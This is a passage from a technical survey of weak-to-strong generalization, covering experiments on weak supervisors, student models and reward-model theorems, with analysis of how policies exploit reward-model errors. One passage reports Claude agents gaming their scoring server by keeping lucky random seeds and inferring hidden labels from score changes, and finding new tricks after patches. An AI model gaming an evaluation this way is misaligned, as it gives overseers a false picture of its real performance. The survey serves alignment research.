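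But the largest λ, which kept the representations closest to the original, gave worse accuracy, so some movement is useful. The best λ was the smallest of the three tried, so a still smaller one might do better. Le and colleagues also point out that their datasets differ in prompts, reply styles and labeling rules all at once, so the experiments can't show that movement of the representations is the only cause of the failures.

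### AI agents searching for better methods

Wen and colleagues reached a PGR of 0.23 by hand, then gave the same problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The copies could train models, share findings on a forum and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. The test pairs came partly from the training sources and partly from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so a method had to handle some change of dataset. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, the copies reached a PGR of 0.97.

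Several of the best methods used the strong model's own opinions, obtained without any labels, to decide which weak labels to trust. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, worked in the following steps:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies.
2. Estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, given the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees with it.
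3. Combine the label and the strong model's opinion into a new probability, weighting each by its estimated reliability.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use the student's predictions to re-estimate them and train again.

Another method reached a PGR of 0.93. It found a signal inside the strong model that stayed consistent when the two replies swapped places, and gave more weight to examples where this signal agreed with the weak label. A much simpler method trained first on the teacher's most confident labels, then on the rest at a lower learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68, well above that of any method the researchers had tuned by hand.

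These scores have the same weakness as OpenAI's early stopping, because the server calculated them from the correct labels. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and the researchers acknowledge that the test set was effectively a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. The PGR of 0.97 is the best of many attempts, chosen using labels that a real weak supervisor wouldn't have.

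Tests on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers tested the two best methods on math and coding problems, where the model judges whether a solution is correct, and allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic's April 2026 summary of the project, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter about double what the hand-tuned methods achieved. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much less accurate on code.

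The gains did not carry over when Wen and colleagues tried one method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the four-step method above, which had a PGR of 0.78. The failed transfer is therefore weak evidence about the methods that scored above 0.9.

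When the researchers asked the large pretrained model to choose between two replies, its preferences were not strong enough to correct the weak labels. This could mean that the model has only a vague representation of what people prefer, so the concept is not salient to it. The researchers suspect instead that they prompted the model poorly, since it had to answer with a single token, A or B, and they did not try letting it reason first.

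Anthropic later gave Claude the different task of training models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Better supervision of preferences has not been shown beyond small models.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs and optimization

A policy can still exploit a reward model with a high PGR, as the worked example with the 99% accurate grader showed. This is partly because accuracy depends only on which of two replies gets the higher score, not on the size of the difference.

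For example, a reward model might rank 999 out of 1,000 pairs correctly, scoring the better reply one point higher each time, but score the worse reply ten points higher in the last pair. Its accuracy is 99.9%. Under the tilting formula with λ = 1, a one-point lead multiplies a reply's relative weight by about 2.7, and a ten-point lead by about 22,000.

Test sets are also too small to reveal rare errors. Le and colleagues' test sets held between 915 and 2,332 pairs. If the starting policy gives a kind of reply that the reward model overrates once in 10,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that no such reply appears in the largest of these test sets, even if the replies there resemble the policy's. A policy that answered 31,000 prompts once each, the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT, would write about three such replies on average and earn a high reward for each.

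Le and colleagues ran one mild test of selection, in which Llama reward models picked the best of four candidate replies from UltraFeedback. The plain student trained on that dataset ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly but found the best reply for only 53.6% of prompts, because the best reply has to outscore all three others. Anchoring raised the second figure to 55.5%. The students trained on other datasets found the best reply for 44% to 49% of prompts. Reinforcement learning searches much harder for high-scoring replies than picking from four does, and the researchers left it for future work.

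Transfer to another dataset is also an easier test than scoring a policy's outputs during training, because the policy moves toward whatever the reward model overrates. Nobody selected Anthropic's helpfulness data to exploit the errors of a reward model trained on HelpSteer3, yet accuracy still dropped close to chance.

The agents in the Claude experiment exploited their own score in a similar way. PGR accurately measured honest work, since the server computed it from correct labels. But some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Others changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones.

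## Experiments on whether the strong model copies the weak supervisor's errors

To find out whether a student's errors came from its supervisor, Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. On yes-or-no questions,

agreement = supervisor's accuracy − share where only the student is wrong + share where both are wrong

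A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. Agreement can be higher than that only if the student repeats the supervisor's errors more often than it errs on questions the supervisor answers correctly. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If the student gets 68 of those right, repeats the supervisor's error on 12 of the other 30, and answers the remaining 18 correctly, they agree on 80 questions. The student scores 86 even though it copied 12 errors, or at least made the same ones.

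With plain training, students' agreement with their supervisor was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, at every model size and on chess, preferences and language questions. This alone doesn't prove copying, because two models can independently miss the same hard question, but the way students changed during training also suggests it.

### Larger students and longer training

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues call this inverse scaling, because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels but reproduce them less well. On a yes-or-no question that the supervisor got wrong, a student that disagrees is right, so this also means larger students corrected more errors. The result is still surprising, because training rewarded them for repeating those errors.

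The researchers suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited data. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, describes this in terms of prior belief. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the truth, but the student starts out favoring the truth.

That tendency may be weaker with human supervisors. A model pretrained on human writing has had far more practice predicting what people say, including their mistakes, than predicting what a small language model says. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore look better than results with human supervisors would.

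More evidence can also overcome the student's leaning, as when accuracy rose and then fell during the single pass over the reward-modeling data. The student saw each example only once, so it was learning how the supervisor tends to be wrong, not memorizing particular examples as in ordinary overfitting. With unlimited data, plain training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. This doesn't contradict inverse scaling, which compares students of different sizes, because the rise and fall happens while training a single student.

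Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report the same overfitting on math problems. They add that simply removing the wrong labels can hurt, because it can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. Their two-stage method improves both labels and questions, and on some models it recovered the whole performance gap.

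A strong model that copies its weak supervisor's errors may still represent the correct answers internally. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier on the internal representations of strong models. The classifier was 72% accurate on representations from the original models and 78% accurate on those from models already fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract, though extracting them still required correct labels.

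### Labels with the same accuracy and different errors

To find out what makes an error easy to copy, Burns and colleagues built equally accurate sets of labels that differed only in which labels were wrong. The cleanest version used simple classifiers trained on a language model's representations of science questions. Each representation is a list of numbers. The weak supervisors received only the first part of the list and the student received all of it, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000.

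The students gained almost nothing over these supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels and flipped some of them at random, so that their accuracy matched the supervisors'. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. The researchers also added random flips to one supervisor's labels. The student trained on them was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

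Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong. If the wrong ones are random, the student does best by giving the true answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. Its average penalty is then 0.61, but it picks the true answer every time because 0.7 is above one half. Now suppose the wrong labels are on the longest 30% of prompts. The student can bring its penalty close to zero by reversing its answer on long prompts, and it is then right only 70% of the time. The labels are equally accurate in both cases, but learning the errors lowers the student's penalty only in the second.

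Burns and colleagues tested this kind of rule by fine-tuning whole language models. Besides the real supervisor's labels, they made five other sets with the same accuracy by flipping:

- random labels
- the labels on the longest prompts
- the labels on the shortest prompts
- the labels about which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the labels that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence

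The last set is the most adversarial, since every error contradicts something the strong model knows well. How far students surpassed their labels varied widely with the type of error. Students trained on the real supervisor's labels often improved for a while and then began to learn the errors. Those trained with labels flipped on the longest prompts learned the errors much sooner, while those trained with randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training.

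In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, so that copying it took no skill. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. This setup is artificial, but the researchers point out that random flips are artificial in the other direction, since human errors are unlikely to be random. A developer also can't easily turn copyable errors into random ones. When the researchers added random noise to real weak labels, students reproduced the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but didn't end up more accurate.

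Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, reach the same conclusion by calculation for students that learn linearly. Their example compares two situations. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' large errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

### The confidence loss

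The confidence loss changes the labels during training by mixing in the student's own opinion. For each batch of examples, training goes through these steps:

1. The student gives each example a probability f that the statement is correct.
2. The procedure rounds these probabilities to 0 or 1. It places the cutoff so that exactly half the batch becomes 1, because half the statements in these balanced tasks are correct.
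3. It computes a new target for each example: target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded opinion.
4. It trains the student toward the target with the usual penalty.

The weight α rises steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, then stays at 0.5, or at 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the weak label for a true statement is 0.2 and the student's probability is 0.9. Plain training pulls the student toward 0.2, the wrong answer. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.6, and with α at 0.75, it is 0.8. Once α reaches 0.5, a weak label can no longer move the target to the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's answer. A supervisor's error can then change that answer only indirectly, through other examples.

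The weak labels have the most influence at the start, when α is small and the student still has to learn which task to do. By the time the student might begin to learn the weak labels' errors, its own predictions make up at least half the target. The method therefore depends on the student learning the task before the errors, which is the order Burns and colleagues saw with real weak labels.

The measurements fit this account. The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, students agreed with the correct labels more often than with the supervisor's labels they had trained on. The loss also reduced late overfitting. With a wide gap and plain training, choosing the stopping point with correct labels gave a PGR about 15 points higher than choosing it with weak labels. With the confidence loss, the advantage was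 about 5 points.

The benefit of the confidence loss depends on a wide gap between supervisor and student, and with smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. EleutherAI tested it with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion, a range where Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect. It beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.135).

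A student's own judgment also helps only if it concerns the quality being trained. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that relies only on the strong model's own judgment, without outside labels. In one test, the preferred poem in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun, which no model could have guessed. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did no better than chance. The confidence loss does include weak labels that can convey such a preference, but the half of its target that comes from the student adds nothing until the student has learned the preference. This may be one reason the loss did worse than plain training when Le and colleagues applied it to preferences.

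### Models that make similar mistakes

If students correct errors that they wouldn't make themselves, a supervisor whose mistakes differ from the student's should be more useful. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

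similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the models' probabilities and, on multiple-choice questions, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

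Goel and colleagues paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the founding paper's language tasks. They measured how similar each pair's mistakes were before the student saw any weak labels, then trained the student with the confidence loss. The more alike the mistakes were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation comes from the accuracy gap between the two models. When the supervisor is far more accurate than the untrained student on a task, their answers differ more and the student has more to learn. After the researchers controlled for this gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically reliable but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. They caution that they haven't shown that similarity causes the smaller gain, since nobody has a good way to make one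 model less similar to another without making it worse.

Goel and colleagues then looked at the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling model got right. Students answered 72% of these correctly, so they copied the supervisor's errors on the other 28%, even though a model of their size could have answered correctly. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, students were right 42% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed from supervisor to student. Some of it may be luck, because when the ceiling model gets a yes-or-no question wrong, any student that gives the other answer is right.

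### Spurious correlations in the labels

A supervisor's errors are easiest to learn when they follow a feature that is only correlated with the right answer. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this in image models, where such features are easy to control. In Waterbirds, one of its four datasets, the type of bird matches the background in 95% of the training pictures, so a teacher trained on them learns to rely partly on the background.

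Liu and colleagues kept the pretrained models fixed and trained only the final layer. When the student's unlabeled pictures had the same imbalance as the teacher's, students beat their teachers on average on all four datasets. The gain shrank when the student's set was more balanced. Balanced data usually corrects such biases, but here the teacher labels the pictures, and it presumably errs most on birds with the unusual background. Raising the share of those pictures from 5% to 50% gives the student ten times as many labels with the same kind of error.

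Their remedy retrains the student on the examples about which it is most confident, using a gentler penalty for contradicting the teacher:

penalty = (1 − p^q) ÷ q

Here p is the student's probability for the teacher's label and q is a number between 0 and 1. The usual penalty, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero, while this one never exceeds 1 ÷ q, so it penalizes the student less for confidently rejecting a wrong label. The retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Burns and colleagues had tried the same penalty on language models, without selecting confident examples, and found no improvement.

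Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which some other feature stands out to a language model more than truthfulness does. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train only on easy examples, and none performed reliably. The confidence loss relies on the strong model's leaning toward the truth, and that leaning may therefore exist partly because no other feature competes with truthfulness in the test datasets.

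### The same errors in reward search

These experiments indicate which of the supervisor's errors will reach the reward model. Errors that follow a learnable rule tend to get through, and a policy can exploit such a rule for reward on every prompt where it applies. Random errors mostly drop out when a strong model fits the labels, and they also average out when a policy trains directly against a noisy grader. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random and independently each time. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. Training is slower than with a perfect grader, but it still favors correct answers.

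The parallel holds only if the noise is new each time an answer is scored. A reward model is a fixed program that always gives the same answer the same score. A policy can exploit an error in that score even if the error follows no pattern that a student could learn. It only has to write the answer once, receive the high score, and write it again. On a fixed set of prompts, a policy can memorize many such isolated errors, much as the weaker models memorized wrong answer keys in the experiments of Rahman and colleagues.

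The incentives also differ. If a student ignores an error that appears in 1% of its labels, its loss rises only slightly. But a policy that already avoids plainly wrong answers, as in the worked example, may be able to raise its score only by exploiting such an error in the reward model.

Larger students copy a weak supervisor's errors less because they are poor at predicting where a smaller model goes wrong. This inverse scaling offers little reassurance about policies trained against weak reward models, because a policy doesn't have to predict those errors when training samples its answers and reinforces the ones that score well.

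Some errors that a student copies easily are less dangerous when a policy is searching for reward. A policy doesn't write its own prompts, so if a grader misjudged answers to long prompts, the policy would learn to answer those prompts badly but couldn't exploit the error more often than long prompts came up. A grader that overrates long answers would be worse, because the policy decides how long its answers are. The flipped-label experiments varied features of the prompt, so they show how readily a student learns a rule but not how often a policy could exploit it.

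A policy can benefit from a grader's errors without searching for them if the two models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to hard questions, without seeing the correct solutions. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes more similar to each other's.

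## Mathematical theories of learning from weak labels

Students drop some of a supervisor's errors and copy others. Several groups have proved conditions under which a student must be more accurate than its supervisor. These results cover fitting labels, so a developer has to check each condition again before relying on them for a policy trained to maximize reward.

### Gain measured by disagreement

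Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the correct number. Pretraining gives each model a fixed representation of its inputs, and fine-tuning only picks a simple function on top of it. The supervisor labels some data, and the student picks, out of all the functions available to it, the one closest to those labels. Charikar and colleagues call the average squared difference that remains between student and supervisor the misfit. They prove that

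student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. A developer can measure the misfit without correct labels, but needs some to estimate the supervisor's error.

The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points defined as the average squared difference between their outputs. The truth T lies inside the set of functions available to the student, the supervisor W may lie outside it, and the student S is the point of the set nearest to W. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions, then the angle at S between W and T is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step from S toward T would bring the student closer to W. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from W to T is at least the sum of the other two squared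 distances, which is the theorem.

The result needs these conditions:

- The error is a squared difference.
- The student's set of functions is convex, as it is when fine-tuning trains only the last linear layer.
- The set contains the correct function.
- The student finds the exact best fit to the weak labels.
- The inputs used to measure the error come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

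The supervisor can be any function. In a second theorem, Charikar and colleagues allow the student's best available function to differ from the truth by a small error ε and give the student only n labeled examples. This adds terms to the bound that are proportional to √ε and to 1/n^(1/4), so making the terms that depend on n ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data.

The requirement that the set contain the truth, at least nearly, matters a great deal. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that a model with a poor representation learned from one with a good representation, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. In one test, models predicted how readily real molecules dissolve in fat. The supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90 for the best student, whose actual error was 1.07. The extra terms were therefore not negligible, although choosing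 the student for which this difference was smallest did pick the best of eight.

If the student can reproduce its supervisor exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain. This is consistent with an experiment by Burns and colleagues in which students given everything they needed to copy the supervisor improved very little.

Reward models usually learn from choices between two answers, with a logarithmic loss instead of a squared one. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes the logarithmic loss. It also relaxes the convexity condition by letting the student be a weighted average of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

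### Errors surrounded by correct labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the student's gain to similarity between examples. They call two examples neighbors if, for instance, one is a paraphrase of the other. Their two main assumptions are expansion and robustness. Expansion means that wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors. Robustness means that the student answers most examples the same way it answers most of their neighbors.

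Suppose a dataset contains three paraphrases of a movie review, two labeled correctly and one incorrectly. A robust student has to answer all three alike. The correct answer disagrees with one training label and the wrong answer disagrees with two, so the correct answer fits the weak labels best.

For a student whose answers never change between neighbors, and which fits the weak labels well enough, the bound is

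student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the share of weak labels that are wrong, and c measures expansion. If c is 0.8, any large enough set containing half of the correctly labeled examples has at least 40% of the wrongly labeled examples as neighbors. This condition applies only to sets that the student model could produce, which makes it possible to estimate c from data.

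Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with a very crude supervisor, a rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative in the reverse case, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model. Among the negative reviews that the rule labeled, 11% of the labels were wrong. A tighter version of the bound limited the student's error to 5%, and its worst error in five training runs was 4%. Among the positive reviews, 33% of the labels were wrong, expansion was weaker, and the bound was 37%. The student's worst error was 35%, slightly higher than the rule's.

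The same approach gives a bound for examples that the supervisor can't label, if those examples have neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled ones. On reviews that the rule left unlabeled, the student's worst error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Earlier theories of this kind assumed that the student almost never changes its answer between neighboring inputs. Lang and colleagues assume only that it is consistent on average. Their bounds hold even if every input has some neighbor that the student answers differently, which is more realistic for a neural network.

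### Early stopping and unshared features

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show that a student can outperform its teacher just by being larger, without pretraining. Both are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training changes only the second layer. The student has many more neurons than the teacher.

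Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyze the same setup in more detail. The teacher fits the correct labels as well as its size allows. The student then starts from zero and learns the teacher's function as a sum of patterns, each at its own speed:

share of a pattern learned by time t = 1 − e^(−ψt)

The learning speed ψ is high for simple patterns and low for intricate ones. Suppose the correct function is a pattern with ψ = 1 and the teacher's errors are in patterns with ψ = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the correct pattern present in the teacher's labels and only 5% of the errors. By t = 1,000 it has learned nearly all of both, so it reproduces the teacher.

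If the error is scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, the student's error can't be lower than the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette show that a well-chosen stopping time achieves this order of improvement when the correct function consists of one kind of pattern. If it combines several kinds, each may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can be smaller. These results assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which simulations support but nobody has proved for this two-stage training. The stopping time in their theorem also depends on the correct function and the teacher's true error, which a developer with only weak labels wouldn't know.

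A student can also gain because it relies on different features from its teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognizing a car's brand, where the strong model uses the logo and the weak one uses the car's whole design. Noise in the weak model's training data causes errors that depend on the design and are nearly independent of the logo. These errors therefore act like random noise for the student, and their effect is proportional to d ÷ N, where d is the number of features the student needs and N is the number of weak labels. This would explain why students in the founding paper easily removed randomly flipped labels.

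*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) gives conditions under which weak-to-strong generalization succeeds or fails in a classification problem, where the student can go from random guessing to near-perfect accuracy. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that, in a random-feature model of regression, the gain from weak-to-strong generalization can be large enough to change the scaling law for test error.

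### Pretraining as a starting point

Most of these theories treat the student's representation as given. Two papers from May 2026 instead follow training step by step. In Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the correct answer depends on a single direction in the space of inputs, and the supervisor uses a slightly wrong one. Yao and colleagues model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabeled data vary most, and the student starts from that direction.

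If the student starts from a random direction, training fails even with correct labels, because the noise in high-dimensional data drowns out the signal. If it starts close enough to the correct direction, its expected squared distance from the truth falls from the starting value toward a floor:

floor = 7δG ÷ μ + 2φ² ÷ μ²

Here δ is the step size, G measures the noise in each training step, μ is how strongly correct labels would pull the student toward the truth, and φ is the largest error that the weak labels cause in that pull.

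By itself, this bound guarantees that the student beats a supervisor outside the region where the theorem applies, but not one inside it. The weak labels exert no pull at the supervisor's own direction, so all the true pull there counts as error, and φ must be at least that large. A supervisor inside the region is therefore at most φ ÷ μ from the truth. The floor is at least twice the square of that distance, so the bound is too loose to show that the student beats that supervisor.

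Yao and colleagues also tested reward modeling with students taken from 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and 317 of OLMo (7 billion), using supervisors with about 1 billion parameters. Students from the earliest checkpoints (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) did poorly after training on weak labels. Students from later checkpoints did better, until performance leveled off. The better a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from a student's representations before this training, the better the student did afterward, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness comparisons. This fits the idea that weak labels work when the concept is already salient in the student.

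### Gradient training of a reward model on weak scores

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a reward model that learns from a weak model's scores. The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on one direction in the input. The weak model has learned only one task. The strong model has a separate group of neurons for each task, and from pretraining it knows a subspace of s dimensions that contains the direction for the task, but not the direction itself. Training repeats these steps:

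1. Draw an input, which represents a prompt and a response, from the strong model's pretrained distribution.
2. Have the weak model score it.
3. Clip the score z to a small range and replace it with z × e^z, which makes the direction easier to detect.
4. Adjust the strong model's first layer to agree with the transformed score.

Awano and Suzuki prove that after about s^1.5 steps, a constant fraction of the neurons for the target task point almost exactly in the correct direction. The neurons for other tasks nearly keep their pretrained directions. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and s = 128, target neurons that started with enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and the other task's neurons stayed at about 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct reward for the target task, with inputs from all directions, pulled the other task's neurons to an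 alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong direction.

The proof covers the features in the first layer but not the accuracy of the scores, because Awano and Suzuki don't analyze the training of the second layer, which combines the features into a score. In the proof, the weak model's error also limits how precisely the strong model learns the target task. The strong model surpasses the weak model in that it learns the weak model's task and keeps its knowledge of other tasks, but the theorem doesn't show that it performs better on the weak model's task.

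### The same theorems when a policy is searching

In all of these theories, the student learns from inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, and most of the theorems bound the average error over that distribution. A policy trained against the student moves away from that distribution. This can matter a lot even if a strong reward model meets every condition of the misfit theorem. Suppose the errors are again 0.30 for the supervisor, 0.12 for the misfit and 0.18 for the student. They could be spread as follows.

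| Kind of answer | Share of starting answers | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | 0.303 | 0.109 |
| Rare | 1% | 0 | 7.2 |
| Average at the start | | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Average once 5% of answers are rare | | 0.29 | 0.46 |

This happens if the student can move toward the supervisor's scores on common answers only by also raising its scores on rare ones. The rare answers count so little in the average that the best fit overrates them by about 2.7 points. A policy rewarded by the student will write more of them, and once they make up about 3% of its answers, the student is a worse judge than its supervisor.

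The conditions of the other theories are exposed too:

| Theory | What the result relies on | What a policy in training can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Wrong labels have many correct neighbors, and the student is consistent on average | Move to answers whose neighbors are mostly wrong too, or find the few on which the student is inconsistent |
| Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | Training stops before the student learns most of the teacher's errors | Find answers on which the errors that remain are largest |
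| Dong and colleagues | The supervisor's errors look like random noise and average out | Repeat any answer that the remaining noise happens to favor |
| Yao and colleagues | Pretraining puts the student near the correct direction | Write answers that lie along the student's remaining error |
| Awano and Suzuki | Nearly all inputs come from the target task's subspace | Leave that subspace as its own distribution changes |

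Yao and colleagues bound the distance between two directions, so their result limits the error on any single answer. That error is at most the steepest slope of the scoring function times the distance times the length of the answer's input vector. This limit is loose for typical answers. With 10,000 input dimensions, a typical input vector has a length of about 100 but extends only about 1 unit along any given direction. If the student's direction is off by a distance of 0.1, the value passed to its scoring function is typically off by about 0.1. It is off by 10 for an input vector of the same length that lies entirely along the error.

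Awano and Suzuki's setup is the closest to reinforcement learning, since the strong model supplies the inputs and the weak model scores them during training. But the distribution of inputs stays the same, and the strong model is not rewarded for producing inputs with high scores.

The theorems do not apply when a policy trains directly against the weak grader, because no model is fit to the weak labels. The argument about neighbors does not carry over either. A student that copies a wrong label incurs a higher loss on the correctly labeled neighbors, but a policy can write the overrated answer without ever writing its neighbors.

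The misfit theorem would hold again if the supervisor labeled the policy's new answers and the student fitted those labels. The guarantee would then be relative to the supervisor's error on the new answers, which could be much larger than 0.30.

### A bound from the change in probabilities

An elementary bound connects a reward model's error before optimization with its error afterward. Let e(y) be the error on answer y, which is never negative, and suppose that training makes no answer more than C times as likely as before. Then

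new error = sum of new probability(y) × e(y) ≤ C × sum of old probability(y) × e(y) = C × old error

If a reward model misjudges 1% of the starting policy's answers, and the new policy is at most C times as likely as the starting policy to give any particular answer, then the reward model misjudges at most C% of the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling, C is at most n, so the bound is 16% when n is 16. When n is 100, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

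The bound can't be improved much without knowing more about the errors. On the easy task of the worked example, convincing wrong answers rose from 1% of the output to about 75% when λ was 100. The bound is exact there because the probability of the misjudged answers rises most.

The bound also leads to a guarantee about the true reward. The proxy reward equals the true reward plus the reward model's error, so the rise in true reward is the rise in proxy reward minus the change in the average error. Therefore

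rise in true reward ≥ rise in proxy reward − (C + 1) × average absolute error at the start

Suppose the reward model is off by 0.01 on average and training raises the proxy reward by 0.20. If C is 10, the true reward rises by at least 0.09. If C is 20, the lower bound is −0.01, so the true reward may have fallen.

Reinforcement learning can make C very large. With C at 1,000, guaranteeing 1% error at the end requires an error of one in 100,000 at the start, which is far too small to detect with the test sets of Le and colleagues.

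C can be large even when the KL divergence is low. If training raises one answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and scales the others down slightly, C is 1,000 but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. When errors can't exceed 1, this answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, so the bound is far too pessimistic. When errors have no upper limit, one such answer can outweigh all the rest. Theories of heavy-tailed reward errors address this case.

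On the reward-model route, a developer can combine this bound with the misfit theorem:

student's error on the new answers ≤ C × (supervisor's error − misfit)

With the earlier figures and C at 5, the limit is 5 × 0.18 = 0.90, compared with an actual error of 0.46 in the table of common and rare answers. A larger misfit lowers the limit but doesn't ensure that the student beats its supervisor, which had an error of only 0.29 in that table.

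### Theories that include a policy

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) connects weak-to-strong learning to policy optimization more directly. It concerns agents, models that carry out a task through a sequence of actions called a trajectory. The method arranges a weak model's trajectories, including failed ones, into trees, then uses direct preference optimization to train the strong model on pairs of better and worse trajectories from those trees. The paper gives a guarantee for this training, but because the pairs come from the weak model's attempts, the guarantee doesn't cover a strong policy that keeps producing new attempts and earning reward from a weak grader.

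Zhu and colleagues train a strong model to match a weak model's shift during alignment. They treat the shift as a reward and look for the strong policy that maximizes it without moving too far from its starting point. Computing that policy directly would require a sum over all possible answers, so they derive a training objective that avoids the sum. The derivation takes the weak model's implied reward as the goal, so it guarantees nothing about the true reward.

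## Experiments that measure overoptimization against a known true reward

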